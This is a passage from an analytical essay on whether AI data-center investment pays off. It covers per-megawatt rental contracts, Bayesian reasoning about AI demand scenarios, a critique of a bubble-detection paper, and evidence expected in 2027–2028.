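| 90 days' notice, after an initial period | Anthropic and Google with SpaceX (HSBC's estimate) | 22–50 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | more than 20 |
| Five years | Nvidia with IREN | 18.2–18.7 |
| Five years or more | Nscale's average | 13.45 |
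| Five years | Microsoft with IREN | 9.7 |

IREN's data center for Microsoft costs about $15 million per megawatt for the building and $29 million for the chips and servers. If the chips last five years and the building 20, each megawatt has to bring in about $9.4 million a year after operating costs to return 10%. Microsoft pays $9.7 million, and electricity alone costs at least $0.7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so IREN earns slightly less than 10%. IREN can accept that because lenders trust Microsoft and charge IREN only about 7%, compared with 9% on debt for its weaker customers.

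Long contracts give a rough idea of what both sides expect, because a buyer who signs for five years is betting on the average rent over those years. Rent that starts at $40 million and halves every year averages $15.5 million over five years, within the range of the five-year contracts. The comparison is imperfect because, as Cape Fear Advisors notes, the companies signed at different times and for different chips, and the buyers' credit differs. Some of the discount also pays for certainty. Even so, the prices are hard to reconcile with an expectation that rents will stay where they are.

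Huang's megawatts also include all the power a site uses, while most of the contracts count only the power that reaches the computers. At IREN the site total is 1.6 times larger, so Microsoft's $9.7 million per megawatt becomes about $6.1 million when measured Huang's way. The gap between his figure and the long contracts is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt a year, almost twice what Microsoft pays IREN and well above the cost of building. If they could sustain that as they add capacity, they would comfortably recover their investment. But much of that revenue comes from AI labs, and some of the labs' money comes from investors. Keeping revenue per megawatt steady will also take a lot of new demand. S&P's 451 Research expects the AI servers due to ship to require more than 60 gigawatts of new data center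 capacity worldwide by the end of 2030. At $9.4 million per megawatt, the owners would need about $560 billion a year from that capacity, before running costs.

### How far one reading should move someone

Suppose somebody thinks saturation and new markets are equally likely. In 2027 a kind of AI work that hardly existed in 2025 reaches $30 billion in yearly sales. They had judged that this had a 60% chance of happening if new markets were opening and a 15% chance if AI use was saturating. The result is four times as likely under new markets, so even odds become four to one:

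0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.80

They should now put 80% on new markets and 20% on saturation. If the market hadn't appeared, they would compare the 40% chance of that result under new markets with the 85% chance under saturation, and put 32% on new markets and 68% on saturation.

A big new market is about as likely under the competition view, in which customers keep most of the gains, as under the new-markets view, so the result has a 60% chance under both. Someone who started with a third on each of the three views would finish with 44% on new markets, 44% on competition and 11% on saturation. The result would make saturation much less likely but wouldn't help them choose between the other two.

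Falling chip rents and falling revenue per megawatt are largely the same evidence, because revenue per megawatt is mostly the hourly rent per chip multiplied by the number of chips. With chips that draw 3 kilowatts each, every extra dollar of hourly rent adds about $2.9 million in revenue per megawatt a year. Someone who counts both declines as separate evidence will be too confident.

The 60% and 15% are guesses, but it helps to write them down before the result arrives. Otherwise people can make almost any outcome fit the view they already hold.

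### Why steady growth is hard to read

Steady sales growth barely changes the odds between the positions, because they all expect some of it. Companies that have never used AI can buy last year's models, so sales can grow for years after the technology has stopped opening new markets. If 40% growth in 2027 were 50% likely if AI keeps opening new markets and 40% likely if it has stopped, seeing that growth would move even odds only to 56 to 44 in favor of new markets.

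Early sales growth is a poor guide to a market's final size. Suppose two markets would both double every year if nothing held them back, and their growth slows in proportion to how full they are. One can reach $200 billion a year and the other $2 trillion. When each has $20 billion in sales, the small one is growing by 90% a year and the large one by 99%. Anthropic's quarterly growth has swung between 47% and 144% in the past year, so nobody could detect a nine-point difference. When each reaches $100 billion, the small market is growing by 50% and the large one by 95%. The difference is then obvious, but companies have already built the data centers.

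A sudden jump in spending has fewer explanations. If law firms' spending on AI went from $1 billion to $20 billion a year within two quarters of a new model's release, the model probably became reliable enough for work that older models couldn't do. The jump could also come from a price increase or from customers switching sellers. Checking how much the firms use AI would test for a price increase, and adding up spending across all sellers would test for switching.

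A year without a jump says less than a year with one, since the next threshold may be only slightly beyond the current models.

### The bubble study

Share prices fail as a simple signal, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes a way to get more out of them. Wang and Chen want to divide the AI industry into layers, from chips to applications, and put each through five steps:

1. Measure how much of a company's revenue or spending really depends on AI, so that a company doesn't count just because its marketing mentions AI.
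2. Estimate what the company is worth from its expected cash flows, under several scenarios, and compare that with its price. The gap is log(price) − log(estimated value).
3. Test whether prices are rising explosively, meaning that each rise tends to produce a larger one. A related test looks for prices that grow faster than exponentially, with swings that come closer and closer together.
4. Compare news coverage, investor enthusiasm and new share sales with the growth in earnings.
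5. Check whether AI revenue covers the cost of the equipment, the running costs and a return on the money invested.

Each layer then gets one of four labels: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble. Wang and Chen would also test whether the combined signals predict large falls in share prices, using data that starts in 2018 or earlier.

They conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They find the prices of the big infrastructure suppliers best supported, and see bubble-like prices among private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects.

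The paper's main weakness is that it doesn't run any of its tests. Its verdict is based on other people's evidence, as it acknowledges, so it deserves about as much weight as a careful review. It also dates from May 2026, before Anthropic published accounts showing that customers' payments now cover its computing bills.

The tests also have problems. Explosive prices can come from explosive growth in a company's real business, as Wang and Chen acknowledge, and Anthropic's revenue has grown explosively. The gap between price and value depends almost entirely on the forecast. PitchBook estimated the 2030 revenue that would justify valuing Anthropic at $965 billion. At a market value of $2 trillion, someone who expects that revenue gets a gap of 0.73, while someone who expects twice as much gets a gap of roughly zero and sees no bubble.

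The fifth step comes closest to the question of whether the buildout pays, but a yearly version of it can mislead. Wang and Chen write the condition as

AI revenue ≥ capex / L + running costs + r × K

where L is the equipment's useful life, K is the money still invested and r is the return that investors want. For a megawatt of IREN's site for Microsoft, with the same lives and 10% return as before, the right-hand side is about $11.7 million in the first year. By the fifth year it is $9.0 million, because less money is still invested. Microsoft pays $9.7 million throughout, so the same contract fails the test at first and passes it at the end.

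Their broad verdict is also hard to prove wrong, because it holds if some AI companies collapse and others thrive, which would happen under almost any of the three positions. A more useful version would specify in advance the layers, the dates and how large a loss would count.

### What falls due in 2027 and 2028

The earliest new evidence will come from rental prices. CoreWeave signed its $40 million contracts in the third quarter of 2026 for three to six months, so the last of them end by March 2027. Renewals close to $40 million would show that demand is keeping up with new supply, while renewals near $20 million would mean that short contracts had fallen to the price of three-year ones. It should also become clear early in 2027 whether anyone will pay $5 an hour for the H200s that Anthropic is giving up.

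Claude Code came out in February 2025, so in 2027 it will stop counting as a new use, meaning one less than two years old. The share of revenue from new uses will then fall sharply unless office agents or something else has grown to replace it, which makes 2027 a much harder test for the new-markets view than 2026 was. Claude Cowork, which launched in January 2026, will count as new until January 2028.

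Spending per existing Anthropic customer will need careful reading in 2027, because growth can't stay at nine times a year from a much larger base. A drop from ninefold to twofold growth would look like a collapse in percentage terms, but doubling October's pace would add $81 billion, more than the $72 billion that Anthropic gained in the first ten months of 2026. If spending by existing customers barely grew while their use kept rising, that would favor the competition explanation.

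Anthropic must also pay the first $70.7 billion of its computing commitments by September 2027, which will show whether customers' payments still cover them. A repeat of the executives' survey in 2027 would be the first to cover a full year of widespread agent use.

The H100s that companies bought in 2023 will be five years old in 2028, and their rents then will directly settle the argument about useful lives, at least for that generation. If they still rent for around $1.50 an hour, the rate needed to cover the cost of a $50,000 chip, five years was a safe assumption. If the rent barely covers electricity, owners who planned on six years will have to write down newer chips too. S&P also plans to add a category for AI foundation models to its industry classification in 2028. This will make listed labs easier to compare, but probably won't separate out Google's AI business.

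Revenue can be checked in the same year, when customers would have to pay about $788 billion if chips last five years. Total revenue of $300 billion would fit both Amodei's slow scenario and saturation, so whether sales were still speeding up would be a better guide by then.
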